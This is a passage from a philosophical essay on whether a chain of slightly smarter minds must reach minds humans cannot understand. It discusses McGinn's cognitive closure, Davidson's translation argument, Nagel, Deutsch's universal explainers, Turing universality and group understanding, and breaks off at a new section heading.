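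Bostrom replies that improving a machine may become easier as it becomes more intelligent. He treats the rate of growth in intelligence as the effort put into improvement divided by the difficulty of improving. In one of his models, effort is proportional to intelligence and difficulty is inversely proportional to it. Intelligence then doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and approaches infinity at 18. As evidence that difficulty falls, Bostrom cites the history of computer hardware, assuming that the effort to improve it was roughly constant. Thorstad answers that this effort was far from constant, as the falling productivity of chip research shows. On this point he has the better evidence, so anyone who expects growth like that in Bostrom's model needs a different argument for it.

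Thorstad uses world population as an example of growth that seemed unstoppable and then slowed. A famous model from 1960 implied that the population would become infinite in 2026, but the 2019 projections he cites have it levelling off at about 11 billion by 2100. That figure is where demographers expected growth to stop, not the largest number of people who could exist. Similarly, researchers might stop improving machines because each improvement was too expensive, long before they reached the most intelligent machine that physics allows, and this would not refute the small-step argument.

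Diminishing returns don't always lead to a ceiling, either. Suppose the first gain is 0.2, the second is half of the first, the third is a third of the first, the fourth is a quarter of the first, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit. The seventh mind is at about 1.52 and so beyond our reach. Progress then becomes extremely slow, but the series still passes level 3 after 12,367 steps. Diminishing returns produce a ceiling only if the gains shrink quickly enough for their total to stay finite, and they answer the small-step argument only if that total is also small. The evidence from drugs, crops and computer chips concerns what further progress costs, and doesn't establish either condition.

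### The anthropic argument

Pereira argues that vast minds will probably never be common because we are not among them. This anthropic argument depends on treating our own experience as a random sample from all experience. He gives larger minds extra weight in the sample because other animals far outnumber people, and without the weighting we should be surprised to find ourselves human. To defend including future minds, he borrows an example from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one, because if everybody bets that way, 5,000 people win and only three lose.

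The main objection is that none of us could have been anyone else, any more than a sheep could have been a cow. Pereira replies that the sampling rule is only a method for estimating probabilities, and that we rely on it whenever we assume our own case is typical. The rule works well in the emerald example, because all 5,003 people are in the same position and none of them knows the century. But a vast mind would never be in our position, since it would know at once that it wasn't human. If such minds don't belong in the sample, we can't infer anything about how many of them there will be from the fact that we are human.

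## Whether there could be concepts no human can grasp

Every mind in the chain, however long it is, might think in concepts that humans could learn. Then only the length and complexity of their reasoning would keep us from understanding them, and people can work through long reasoning given enough time and paper. The fourth premise of the small-step argument, that a large enough gain puts a mind beyond our understanding, is much easier to defend if there are concepts no human can grasp.

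### What is closed to a monkey

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn argues that a kind of mind may be unable to form certain concepts, which he calls cognitive closure. He starts with other animals. Minds evolved, as bodies did, so they come in different kinds with different powers and limits. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat can't, and we may be able to grasp properties that a monkey can't, such as being an electron. Electrons are no less real because monkeys can't think about them.

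McGinn sees no reason to expect this series to end with a species that can know everything, and asks how the same claim would sound if made about Cro-Magnons. The example is weak, because Cro-Magnons were early modern humans with brains much like ours, and a Cro-Magnon child raised today could probably learn physics.

A limit on the senses need not limit thought. We can't see radio waves, but we have a concept of them. McGinn describes a type of mind whose senses would limit its thought, because all its ideas are copies of what it has perceived. (David Hume believed that human minds work like this.) Such a mind could never think of atoms, so it could never explain why heating a gas in a closed container raises its pressure, though it might still notice that there was something to explain.

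John Locke thought we were in roughly this position about the nature of matter, but McGinn admits that Locke now seems to have been wrong. So we may be unable to tell a problem that is closed to us from one that nobody has solved yet.

McGinn's own example is consciousness. He assumes that some natural property of the brain explains why we are conscious, and he argues that we will never form a concept of it. Looking inward, we find experiences but not how they depend on the brain, and when we study the brain itself we find only things arranged in space, which no matter how they are arranged don't seem to explain an experience. Physicists inferred that molecules existed by imagining smaller versions of objects they could see, but smaller versions of what we see in the brain would not explain experience any better. McGinn adds that a complete theory would have to describe what a bat's experience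 of echolocation is like, which he thinks no human can conceive.

Most of these steps rely on our failure to imagine a suitable discovery, but nobody in Locke's day had imagined an electromagnetic field either. Diana Pérez points out that one of McGinn's main reasons for believing in closure is his view that the mind is modular, meaning that it consists of specialised faculties. If people instead have a general ability to form concepts, the comparison with rats and monkeys is much less convincing.

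Even if McGinn is right about consciousness, his example does little to support the small-step argument. He thinks the missing theory may be fairly simple, since consciousness appeared early in evolution, well before language. In his view, we can't grasp the theory because it requires a kind of concept we can't form, so a large increase in general intelligence would make no difference. He writes that our descendants "will still be stumped", however big their frontal lobes grow, as long as they base their concepts on perception and introspection.

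A mind a thousand steps up the chain could therefore share our blind spot, and a mind built differently might lack it even if it were no more intelligent than ours. McGinn can just about imagine a mind that thinks about brains and experiences by pure reasoning, as we think about numbers. He leaves open whether any possible mind could solve the problem. If none could, higher minds would lack the concept too, so the problem would not make them incomprehensible to us.

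A defender could reply that a long chain is likely to include a change of design somewhere. That is plausible, but then the later minds would be beyond us because of the change of design rather than the gain in intelligence.

### Truths that never feel natural

People often say they can't understand something when they only mean that it never feels natural. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional cube, but a student can work out how many corners and edges it has. An ordinary cube consists of two squares, with each corner of one joined to the matching corner of the other, which gives 2 × 4 = 8 corners and 2 × 4 + 4 = 12 edges. A four-dimensional cube consists of two ordinary cubes joined the same way, so it has 2 × 8 = 16 corners and 2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

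In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) argue that McGinn overlooks this difference. McGinn wants to show that we could never even represent the true theory of consciousness, but they think his arguments show at most that we could never find it intuitive. Scientists might write the theory down, test it and use it, and still feel that it explained nothing.

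McGinn had considered a similar suggestion. We know experiences by introspection and brains by perception, so perhaps the link between them would baffle us even if we already had the right explanation. He replied that we can make sense of a link between something we see and something we touch, and that if God told us the answer, we would not stay puzzled. But the second point is only a guess about how we would react. Physicists have calculated successfully with quantum mechanics for a century and still disagree about what it means, so a theory can evidently work well and still leave people baffled.

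A concept that never felt natural to us would not put a mind beyond our understanding in the strong sense, since we could still learn to reason with it. A truth that was just too long for us to state would not do so either. Hofweber (2018), in *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, considers the distances between every pair of grains of sand on Earth. With about 10²⁴ grains, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ distances. Nobody could live long enough to state them all, but we could state any one of them. Hofweber calls a fact completely ineffable only if we could not think or state it even with unlimited time and memory.

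Being unable to grasp a concept would be a deeper kind of ignorance than most. *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation* (2018) gives the example of whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* was odd, which we will never know but can still ask. If a fact is completely ineffable, we can't even ask whether it is so.

Nobody can give an example of an ineffable fact, because stating it would prove that it wasn't ineffable. Like McGinn, Hofweber argues from lesser creatures instead. In a short piece for Oxford University Press (2017), he observes that a squirrel can't represent the fact that there is an economic crisis in Greece. We can, and gods or aliens might be able to represent facts that we can't.

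But if there are ineffable facts, it is odd that we never seem to encounter them. We might expect to notice something now and then that none of our concepts could describe. Hofweber raises this puzzle in *Ineffable facts deep ignorance and the sub algebra hypothesis part 2* (Blog of the APA, 2017), and his solution borrows an idea from algebra. Adding even numbers together never gives an odd one. Similarly, the facts we can represent might be connected so that explaining one never leads to a fact we can't represent.

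This would explain why we don't notice anything, but it would also mean that the world looks to us just as it would if there were no ineffable facts. It also doesn't fit McGinn's example, because he thinks we can state the fact of consciousness but not its explanation.

### Davidson's chain of translators

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, doubts that we can make sense of a wholly alien way of thinking. He was attacking the popular idea that different peoples or periods have different conceptual schemes, or ways of organising experience, and that ideas in one may have no equivalent in another. Davidson noticed that defenders of this idea always describe the foreign scheme in their own language. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, for example, thought Hopi and English were too different to match up, but he used English to convey what Hopi sentences meant.

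Davidson proposes that two groups share a conceptual scheme if their languages can be translated into each other. Anyone with a completely alien scheme would then have a language no significant part of which we could translate. A quick argument against the existence of such a language is that any evidence that we couldn't interpret an activity in our language would also be evidence that the activity wasn't language. Davidson accepts the conclusion but finds the argument unsatisfactory, because it does little more than *define* a language as something we can translate.

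He gives it some support. To treat a noise as an assertion, we have to credit the speaker with fairly specific beliefs and intentions. It is hard to see how we could know, for instance, that someone believes perseverance keeps honour bright if we couldn't translate any of their words.

Davidson then considers an objection much like the later small-step argument. Suppose we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian into English. Enough small differences, each manageable for a translator, would have added up to a difference that no translator could manage. If we imagine a long enough sequence of languages, each close to the one before, we seem to reach a language whose speakers have concepts entirely alien to ours.

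The objection depends on translatability not being transitive, just as understanding need not be transitive in the chain of minds. But the speakers in Davidson's chain don't have to be increasingly intelligent. Plutonians could be as intelligent as we are and have different concepts because they live differently.

Davidson answers that the example adds nothing new, because we would first have to know that the Saturnian was *translating* Plutonian. The Saturnian might tell us so, but we would be relying on our own translation of Saturnian. If a speaker seemed to claim to be translating noises we couldn't understand, we would begin to wonder whether we had misunderstood the claim.

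We could check whether Saturnians mean by "translate" what we mean. Suppose that people had traded, argued and joked with Saturnians for fifty years, that their translations had almost always worked, and that whenever Saturnians claimed to be translating French, the result agreed with our own translation. We would have ordinary evidence about what their word for "translate" means, and it would be strange to disregard it the first time they applied the word to Plutonian. Davidson holds that to understand other speakers we must "count them right in most matters". The Saturnians should get the same benefit of the doubt when they say that they are translating.

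### Impossible or only unrecognisable

Davidson concludes that we "could not be in a position to judge" that others had concepts radically different from ours, which is a limit on what we could find out. Even if he is right that we could never be sure what the Saturnian was doing, there could still be Plutonians with thoughts we could never share. The small-step argument claims only that incomprehensible minds are possible, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising one.

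Davidson does have an argument for the stronger claim that the idea makes no sense, and it relies on the concept of truth. Speakers with an alien scheme would have to hold beliefs that were largely true but untranslatable. Davidson thinks that we don't understand truth in a language at all apart from translation. He draws on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language to imply, for each sentence in it, a statement like this one:

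"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half of the statement translates the German sentence into English. If a Plutonian sentence has no translation, we have nothing to put in the second half, so Davidson thinks we have no idea what it would mean to call the sentence true.

But a Plutonian logician could state a theory of truth for Plutonian in Plutonian, and it would meet Tarski's requirement without using English. Our inability to complete the statement shows that we can't give the theory, but it doesn't follow that there is no truth for the theory to describe. We also seem to understand the idea of a true sentence that we can't translate. Someone who knows no Hungarian can suppose that the headline in a Hungarian newspaper is true. Davidson could reply that the headline has a translation, which this reader doesn't know, so the example doesn't settle the matter.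 Still, it suggests that we can think about truth in general without knowing the translation.

The small-step argument also leads to a case that Davidson mentions in passing and sets aside, an asymmetry in which speakers of one language can translate another but not the other way round. A superior mind might be able to translate everything we say, while much of what it says has no equivalent in English. It could still talk to us about the weather, so we would not doubt that it had a language.

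Davidson discusses languages that we can translate only in part. If a ketch sails past and your friend calls it a yawl, they may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other or may use the word "yawl" differently from you. You choose whichever interpretation makes better sense of everything else your friend says and does. Davidson thinks that no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to treat a disagreement as a difference in concepts rather than in beliefs.

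A chemist from 1700 given a modern textbook could understand the parts about salt and water but not the sentences about electrons. Those sentences would not look like false claims about familiar things, and the chemist would have no good reason to call them meaningless, especially if the book's recipes worked. The chemist could eventually learn what they mean, but would be right to suspect a missing concept long before then.

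Davidson therefore gives us good reasons to distrust anyone who claims to have found an utterly alien language, but much weaker reasons to rule out a mind that has all our concepts and some others. A chain that starts with human beings and loses no abilities would lead to such minds. Davidson also did not claim that all speakers share a single scheme. He wrote that if it makes no sense to say that schemes differ, it makes no sense to say that they are one.

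### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere*, Nagel argues against the claim that whatever exists must be something we could conceive. The claim rules out only things that nobody with a mind like ours could ever conceive, so it allows for learning. Edward gives the example of a person who has never seen snow and can't yet think of it falling, but could learn to. Nagel finds the claim "crazily self-important" at first sight, given how small a part of the universe we are.

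Nagel attributes the view that there could be no such concepts to Davidson, among others, and answers it with his example of people with a permanent mental age of nine. He imagines that one of them wonders whether there are things none of them could ever understand. We can see that there are. Yet someone in their community could repeat Davidson's argument about truth word for word and conclude that the question made no sense. We therefore need some reason to think the argument works for us if it fails for them.

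Whether the comparison carries over to adults depends on why these people fail. If they can't learn calculus because they lose track of long explanations, it might be beyond them only in practice, and a slower course with better notes might be enough. A person's mental age doesn't settle this, because it means only that they do about as well on a set of tests as an average child of that age. That is little evidence of what forty years of excellent teaching could achieve. We can't find out by teaching ordinary nine-year-olds for that long either, because they would grow up in the meantime.

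Suppose instead that no teaching could ever give them the concept of a limit, on which calculus depends. A line would then separate them from the adults who can learn it, and an opponent of Nagel could say that anyone who has crossed this line can learn anything. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children begin to reason about abstract and hypothetical matters at about eleven or twelve, which would put a line in roughly the right place. Later psychologists have found the change more gradual than he did.

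Nagel's example of people with a mental age of nine makes it reasonable to suspect that some truths are beyond adults as well. If such people could never learn some truths, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the last limit on understanding fell in the few years between nine and adulthood. An opponent could avoid the coincidence by saying that they could eventually learn everything, which is hard to believe, though nobody has proved it false. The example still doesn't establish that any truths are beyond adults, because there may be no further limit above the adult level.

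In *Has Nagel uncovered a form of idealism?*, Edward applies the same comparison to our own minds. A philosopher might identify a feature of mental life that people with a permanent mental age of nine have but can't conceive of. Our mental life might likewise have features we can't conceive of. Edward also defends Davidson against Nagel's charge of idealism, which he takes to be the view that nothing exists independently of minds. Someone can hold that everything is the sort of thing we could conceive of and still accept that mountains existed before there was anyone to think about them.

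### Translation without understanding

Davidson and Nagel may disagree less than they seem to. In his earlier paper, Edward points out that a person can know every word of an explanation and still be unable to understand it, like the child who can't follow the checkmate in four moves. Everything a superior being says might therefore have an English translation that no human could follow. Davidson could then be right that our language can express every truth, even if Nagel is right that some truths are beyond us.

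Richardson (2026) similarly separates language from understanding in *How to Speak an Alien Language*, a reply to the philosopher Matti Eklund. Eklund argued in 2024 that reality may have a structure that human languages can't present. We usually talk about objects and their properties, as in "Socrates is wise". An alien language might be about neither, and might have types of expression that ours lacks. Eklund accepts that we could *describe* such a structure from the outside, but thinks that only an alien language could show how it is put together.

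Suppose we overhear angels using the word "flurg" for something of this kind. We can introduce our own word, F, and stipulate that it refers to whatever "flurg" refers to. People often name things this way. For example, the police can call whoever robbed the shop "Pete the Robber" without knowing who it was. Eklund objects that F would still not represent the thing in the way the angels' word does.

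Richardson answers that we could copy the structure as well as the reference. Even the single letter A could mean "Socrates is wise" and display the parts of that fact. Let the crossbar stand for Socrates and the upside-down V for being wise, and let the join between them stand for his having that property. In general, we need a mapping *h* from their expressions to ours that preserves the way they combine:

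*h*(*a* ∗ *b*) = *h*(*a*) ∘ *h*(*b*)

Here ∗ is the angels' way of combining two expressions and ∘ is ours. Under this mapping, translating a combined expression gives the same result as translating its parts and combining the translations. If we can always set up such a mapping, human languages can represent anything that any language can.

Richardson doesn't think this would make us the angels' equals. An angel who hears "flurg" in a sentence simply has the thought the sentence expresses, while we might only know *that* the sentence means such and such. He therefore suggests calling a language alien if understanding it directly takes mental resources that human languages don't require. Humans could speak such a language and report correctly what its sentences mean, yet lack the kind of understanding they have of their own languages.

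This is a more plausible account of an incomprehensible mind than one on which we can't refer to its thoughts at all. Referring to something is easy and gives us little understanding of it. A person can repeat that quarks have "colour", and even translate it into French, without being able to infer anything from it. Copying the structure would give us more, because we might then be able to check the angels' reasoning line by line, as a student can check a formal proof without knowing what the theorem is about. It is less clear that we could tell which lines mattered or why anyone would want to prove them. But Richardson only defines such languages, and his definition gives no reason to think that minds further up the chain would speak one.

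Hofweber is less sure that there is anything beyond our concepts to argue about. His argument from lesser creatures assumes, as most people do without noticing, that "all the facts" refers to a collection of things that exists whatever language we speak. He suspects that the phrase only lets us generalise over what we could say in our own language. On that reading, "some facts are ineffable for us" is false, because every fact it covers is one we could state. Hofweber calls this a form of idealism and thinks the reasons for it are good but not conclusive. But the people with a mental age of nine could use the same reasoning to show that no fact was ineffable for them, and they would still be unable to understand calculus.

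## Whether a general mind with tools can understand anything

Anyone who thinks human adults can understand anything needs a reason to believe that humans have crossed a threshold above which every mind can learn everything. The best model for such a threshold comes from the theory of computing. Simple machines differ in what they can calculate, but once a machine is general enough, it can calculate whatever any other machine can, and only its speed and memory matter.

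### One machine for every program

In 1936 Alan Turing set out to define what a person can calculate by following rules. He pictured someone working on paper divided into squares. As Harvey Mudd College's *Turing Machines* explains, he assumed the person sees only a limited number of squares at a time and has finitely many "states of mind". A Turing machine has similar limits. It reads one square of a long tape at a time and follows a table of rules. Each rule specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next, given the current state and the symbol in the square.

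Three rules are enough to add one to a number in binary. Start at the right-hand digit:

- If the square contains 1, write 0 and move one square to the left.
- If it contains 0, write 1 and stop.
- If it is blank, write 1 and stop.

Given 1011, which is eleven, the machine turns the last two 1s into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1. The result is 1100, or twelve.

Turing then showed that we don't need a new machine for each task. A table of rules is a list of symbols, so we can write it on the tape next to the data. He designed a universal machine that reads any table and does what the machine with those rules would do. *Turing on Computation, Memory and Behavior* compares the table on the tape to a stored program, which lets one phone play chess and forecast the weather without any change to its circuits. Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing machinery and intelligence* that digital computers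 can mimic any other machine that moves between distinct states.

All this assumes unlimited time and tape. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some computable functions may need more memory than we could build from all the atoms in the universe. So "universal" means able in principle to do whatever any computer can do.

### From universal computers to universal explainers

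The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, applies this result to minds. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he argues that all thinking is a form of computation and that a universal computer can carry out the computations of any other, so human brains can think anything that an artificial mind can. In his view, only speed and memory could limit us, and technology can make up for both.

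His book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) contains a fuller version, which the forum post *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes at length. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if Rees means we lack speed and memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees means that no such help would be enough, Deutsch thinks he is claiming that the world can't be explained, which is no better than believing in the supernatural. Deutsch concludes that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that anyone can.

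Hanson had reached a similar view by 1998, starting from language. He argued that our best theories of language, logic and computation all distinguish restricted systems from general ones, which can express a wide range of claims. Animals have impressive skills but little ability to abstract from their experience, and our ancestors gained that ability along with general language. If this ability is what a goldfish lacks, a greater mind should be able to explain itself to us, since we have it. Hanson thought that even some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if we explained it in enough detail, though such a program probably does no more than store sentences and draw conclusions from them.

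Deutsch's comparison with the supernatural is weak. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make atoms supernatural, so something can be explicable to one kind of mind but not to another. He could answer that chimpanzees don't explain anything and we do, but that assumes a mind that can explain some things can explain everything. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* sides with Rees on the grounds that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. That doesn't establish a limit either, since selection didn't design us to read and most people can learn to.

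A different problem with the argument from computation is that a laptop is as universal as a brain, yet explains nothing without the right software. Deutsch accepts that software matters. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, the podcaster Sam Harris (2016) asked him why aliens might not find us as hard to teach as we would find a chicken. Deutsch answered that a chicken has too little memory and doesn't know how to learn a language. He guessed that a chimpanzee's brain could hold that knowledge, but that we could only put it there through surgery on a tiny scale.

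This guess weakens Deutsch's own case. If he is right, a brain can be large enough for a way of thinking that no teacher could give it. We might be in that position relative to a greater mind. A thought that we could have only after brain surgery is beyond our understanding in the strong sense, which holds our kind of mind fixed. Deutsch therefore has to claim that people already have the software that matters and that no higher kind exists. He is more cautious in the book, where he calls it his "guess" that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer.

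Harris also asked Deutsch to imagine that a plague in 1850 had killed everyone with an IQ above 100, and that none of the survivors' descendants ever exceeded it. Nobody would have discovered the theory of computation, so Harris thinks it would have been beyond their understanding. Deutsch replied that IQ depends on knowledge and culture rather than hardware, and that something like this did happen. For hundreds of thousands of years, our ancestors could learn complicated skills from one another, yet they made almost no progress. He blames cultures that suppressed every new idea, a claim that is hard to check. Even if he is wrong about culture, the people in Harris's example might have learned about the universal machine from a good teacher, though they could never have invented it.

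The forum writer DragonGod defends a view close to Deutsch's, arguing that an ant's brain may be a universal computer too, but nobody can teach an ant to program it, whereas people are "universal learners". One commenter asked whether this is true of a person with an IQ of 70, then 80, then 90. If universality is all or nothing, it must begin at some level, and DragonGod should be able to say roughly where. If it comes in degrees, a greater mind could have more of it than we do. The best reply is probably Hanson's, that the line is sharp and everyone who has mastered a language is above it. A small change in a limited computer's rules can indeed make it universal, but we can't tell from Turing's mathematics whether language does the same for people's understanding.

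### Running a mind without understanding it

Universality guarantees that we could carry out the steps of any program. Calculemus' *CT thesis* lists the conditions for a mechanical method, including that the person carrying it out needs "no insight or ingenuity". A child could follow the three rules above without realizing that they have anything to do with numbers.

Suppose you had the complete program of your neighbour's brain and worked through it by hand, at one operation a second. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, as estimated, one second of your neighbour's thought would take you about 32 million years. You would carry out every step of a thought about lunch without knowing that it was about lunch. Working through a greater mind's program in the same way would tell you no more about its thoughts.

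In 1980 the philosopher John Searle made a related point. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following an English rulebook for handling Chinese characters. The man's written answers are so good that people outside take him for a native speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding. Many critics reply that the whole room, including the man, the rulebook and the notes, understands Chinese, which may be true even though the man himself does not.

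Searle has also described the idea that the mind is a program as a mere metaphor, like earlier comparisons with steam engines and telegraphs. According to an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, it is not a metaphor, because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. If so, a computer could have thoughts, but it doesn't follow that a person who carried out its program by hand would share them.

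Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." A commenter on *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* replies that in that case the understanding belongs to Einstein and the pencil together. The pencil was useful to Einstein because the important results went back into his head, where he could reason further with them. The commenter adds that as a small child he could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but he would have had no idea why he was doing it and couldn't have worked out the rules again if he had forgotten them.

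Another commenter uses the Ackermann function, which has three rules:

*A*(0, *n*) = *n* + 1

*A*(*m*, 0) = *A*(*m* − 1, 1)

*A*(*m*, *n*) = *A*(*m* − 1, *A*(*m*, *n* − 1))

The third rule applies when *m* and *n* are both above zero. The values start small, with *A*(2, 2) = 7 and *A*(3, 3) = 61, but *A*(4, 2) has 19,729 digits. With an endless notebook and endless time, the commenter could calculate *A*(5, 5) and still not understand the result. A student can also understand, without doing the calculation, that it must end, because each rule refers only to cases with a smaller *m*, or with the same *m* and a smaller *n*.

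Deutsch could fairly reply that by "explaining" he means more than carrying out steps. If we had a greater mind's program, we could study it, look for patterns and try to describe what its parts do. But Turing's result doesn't guarantee that we would succeed. For that, Deutsch would also have to show that people can form any concept the description needs, which McGinn denies.

### Too much to hold in mind

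DragonGod thinks that any concepts no human can fully grasp are only too large for our working memory, and that pen and paper can compensate for that. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that working memory holds about seven items, and later estimates are nearer four. People work around this limit by grouping items. After looking at a position from a real game for a few seconds, a chess master can reproduce most of it, but does little better than a beginner when the pieces are placed at random.

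A Turing machine reads only one square of its tape at a time, which is even less than we can hold in mind, but it can calculate anything that a machine reading many squares at once can. So a small working memory is no obstacle to calculation. Understanding may be different if it requires us to hold many things in mind at once to see how they bear on one another. Paper can store those things, but we still have to read it a little at a time, and grouping them helps only if they fall into groups.

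The four-colour theorem has a proof too long for anyone to take in. Four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved this in 1976 by supposing that some maps need five colours and considering the smallest such map. They showed that it must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. In more than a thousand hours, their computer checked that any map that needs five colours and contains one of these arrangements can be reduced to a smaller map that also needs five. That contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

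The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey this proof, and that our confidence in it therefore rests partly on trusting a machine. Mathematicians later cut the number of arrangements to 633, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier used a computer to check the whole proof in formal logic. Many mathematicians still feel they don't know *why* four colours are enough. But the theorem isn't beyond human understanding, because its strategy fits into a paragraph and a patient person could in principle check any one of the cases.

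There may be a short, illuminating proof that nobody has found. But it follows from Turing's work that some short theorems have only enormous proofs. Suppose that, in a sound system of axioms strong enough for arithmetic, every theorem of *n* symbols had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could work out from *n*. A computer could then discover whether any statement was a theorem by trying every possible proof up to that limit, and so could decide whether any given program eventually stops, which Turing proved impossible. A mind that could take in proofs a million times longer than we can might therefore see as a whole some theorems that we could only check piece by piece.

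### Whether a billion years is long enough

A thought that would take us a billion years to understand is beyond us only in practice, because "in principle" allows unlimited time. Mathematicians are used to this assumption, but it stretches the ordinary meaning of "able" a long way. For example, a person working by hand would need a billion years to get through about half a minute of another person's thoughts.

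More time also doesn't increase how much a brain can hold. Deutsch told Harris that if an alien's knowledge took up a terabyte and our brains held only about 100 gigabytes, we could enlarge our brains. But that would change the kind of mind we have. A student who lived for a billion years with an ordinary brain could keep the terabyte in notebooks, but would forget the early volumes while reading the later ones. Extra time helps with a long thought that can be worked through in parts, but not with one that a person has to hold in mind all at once, if any such thoughts exist.

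A commenter in DragonGod's discussion imagines a being that puts you in a simulated world with eternal youth, endless resources and everything people have ever written. You can also summon helpers, as long as they are no more intelligent than you. The commenter asks whether you would be sure to find a way out that a superintelligence would soon notice.

With endless time, you would eventually escape if the instructions for leaving fit on a page. There are roughly 10²⁸⁶³ possible pages of 2,000 letters and spaces, so you could write out every one and try whatever it told you to do. You might still not understand why the instructions had worked, because endless time guarantees only that you can find any short text, not that you will understand it.

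### What tools add

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, make a case that depends less on endless time. They argue that McGinn and others who believe in permanent mysteries focus too much on a single unaided brain. Instruments turn ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into something we can see, and writing adds to our memory. Scientists use mathematics and computers to model the climate, which none of them could do in their head. They can also rely on other people, including earlier generations. Because we can keep combining these tools in new ways, Boudry and colleagues compare human beings to a universal computer and other animals to an adding machine.

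In one thought experiment, alien anthropologists visit the Earth 40,000 years ago. They observe that humans evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. They are wrong, since humans now understand both with brains that have hardly changed.

Tools can even improve our intuitions. Analogies, for example, can build on one another. Ernest Rutherford compared the atom to the solar system, which people had once found hard to picture too. Isaac Newton had helped them by describing a cannonball fired from a mountain so fast that it circles the Earth. Physicists who have worked with quantum mechanics for years can often estimate an answer before they calculate it. Boudry and colleagues don't claim that this is complete understanding. They think that if we reach a limit, it will be more like a swamp than a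 wall, with each step taking more effort than the last.

They therefore demand that anyone who believes in a permanent mystery show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring us closer to solving it. They add that McGinn would need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that we can't understand it, and his own view rules out that knowledge. This is a fair reply to his confidence that we will never succeed. But nobody can examine tools that don't exist yet, so nobody could meet the demand even if some things *were* beyond our understanding. Failure to meet it is therefore no evidence that we can understand everything.

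An endless supply of combinations doesn't have to cover everything, either. One of DragonGod's commenters points out that a notation for writing any whole number may have no way to write a fraction. The story of the alien anthropologists is a good warning against hasty pessimism, but we could only tell such a story about ideas that people did come to understand.

Even if we could explain every part of the world, some minds might still think about it in ways we couldn't follow. *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science* (Vlerick, 2017) separates limits on what we can explain from limits on which ways of thinking we can follow. For example, we could know as much about electrons as alien scientists do and still find their theory unintelligible because of how they represent electrons.

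The answer also depends on what counts as a tool. A review of Deutsch's book on the site Fourmilab includes "our own intellectually transcendent descendents" among our possible tools. If minds greater than ours count as our tools, then we can "understand" anything they can, but only because the claim is no longer about our own minds.

### Who understands a Boeing 747

People often say that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747, although groups of people design, build and repair them. Probably no physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, but Boudry and colleagues think that the scientific community does. Hanson had already argued in 1998 that even if one person can cope with only so much complexity, all of us together have no such limit.

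When many engineers each know part of an aircraft, it isn't obvious that anyone understands the whole. Suppose one engineer knows that ice on a sensor gives a false speed reading, and another knows that a false reading makes the autopilot lower the nose. Until they talk, neither knows that ice can make the plane dive, even though together they have all the information needed to work it out. In a well-run company, engineers do talk. A chief designer understands in outline how the parts fit together, and specialists understand each part in detail. No single person has both the outline and all the details in mind, but nothing about the aircraft is beyond human understanding, since any competent engineer could learn any part in a few years.

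In a thought experiment published in 1978, the philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China imitating a brain, with each person doing the job of one nerve cell and sending signals by radio. If a large enough population imitated a greater mind this way, someone might say that the group understood whatever that mind understood. But nobody in the group would know what the thoughts were about, and they couldn't find out by asking one another.

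If that counted as human understanding, people could understand any mind they were numerous enough to imitate. Groups therefore support universality only when their members understand the pieces and can explain them to each other. The 747 and the proof of the four-colour theorem both meet this condition. We don't know whether the thoughts of a mind far up the chain would also divide into pieces a person could understand.

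### What universality would leave of the argument

If people could learn any thought, the fourth premise of the small-step argument would be false in its strong sense, but the chain of steps would still lead to minds that we could not understand in practice.

Suppose an ordinary human mind's best idea takes a day of study to understand, and the best idea of each mind up the chain takes 10 per cent longer than the one before. The 108th mind's best idea would take more than 80 years, and the 307th's would take longer than the universe has existed. Tools that made us a thousand times faster would let us understand the best ideas of only 73 more minds within an 80-year life.

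DragonGod accepts something like this and expects an advanced AI to solve, in a reasonable time, problems that would take human scientists centuries. One commenter replies that it makes no practical difference whether such a machine could have a thought that no human could understand even "in a billion years". Someone who wants to check the machine's work this week can't follow a thought that takes a century to understand, any more than they could follow one that nobody could ever understand.

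## Whether understanding can be passed up the chain

Someone who can't follow a far superior mind might get help from the minds in between. According to the relay argument, if each mind can match or follow the next one up, the lowest can reach the highest, however long the chain. It uses the same chain of small steps as the small-step argument but comes to the opposite conclusion.

### From IQ 100 to IQ 1000

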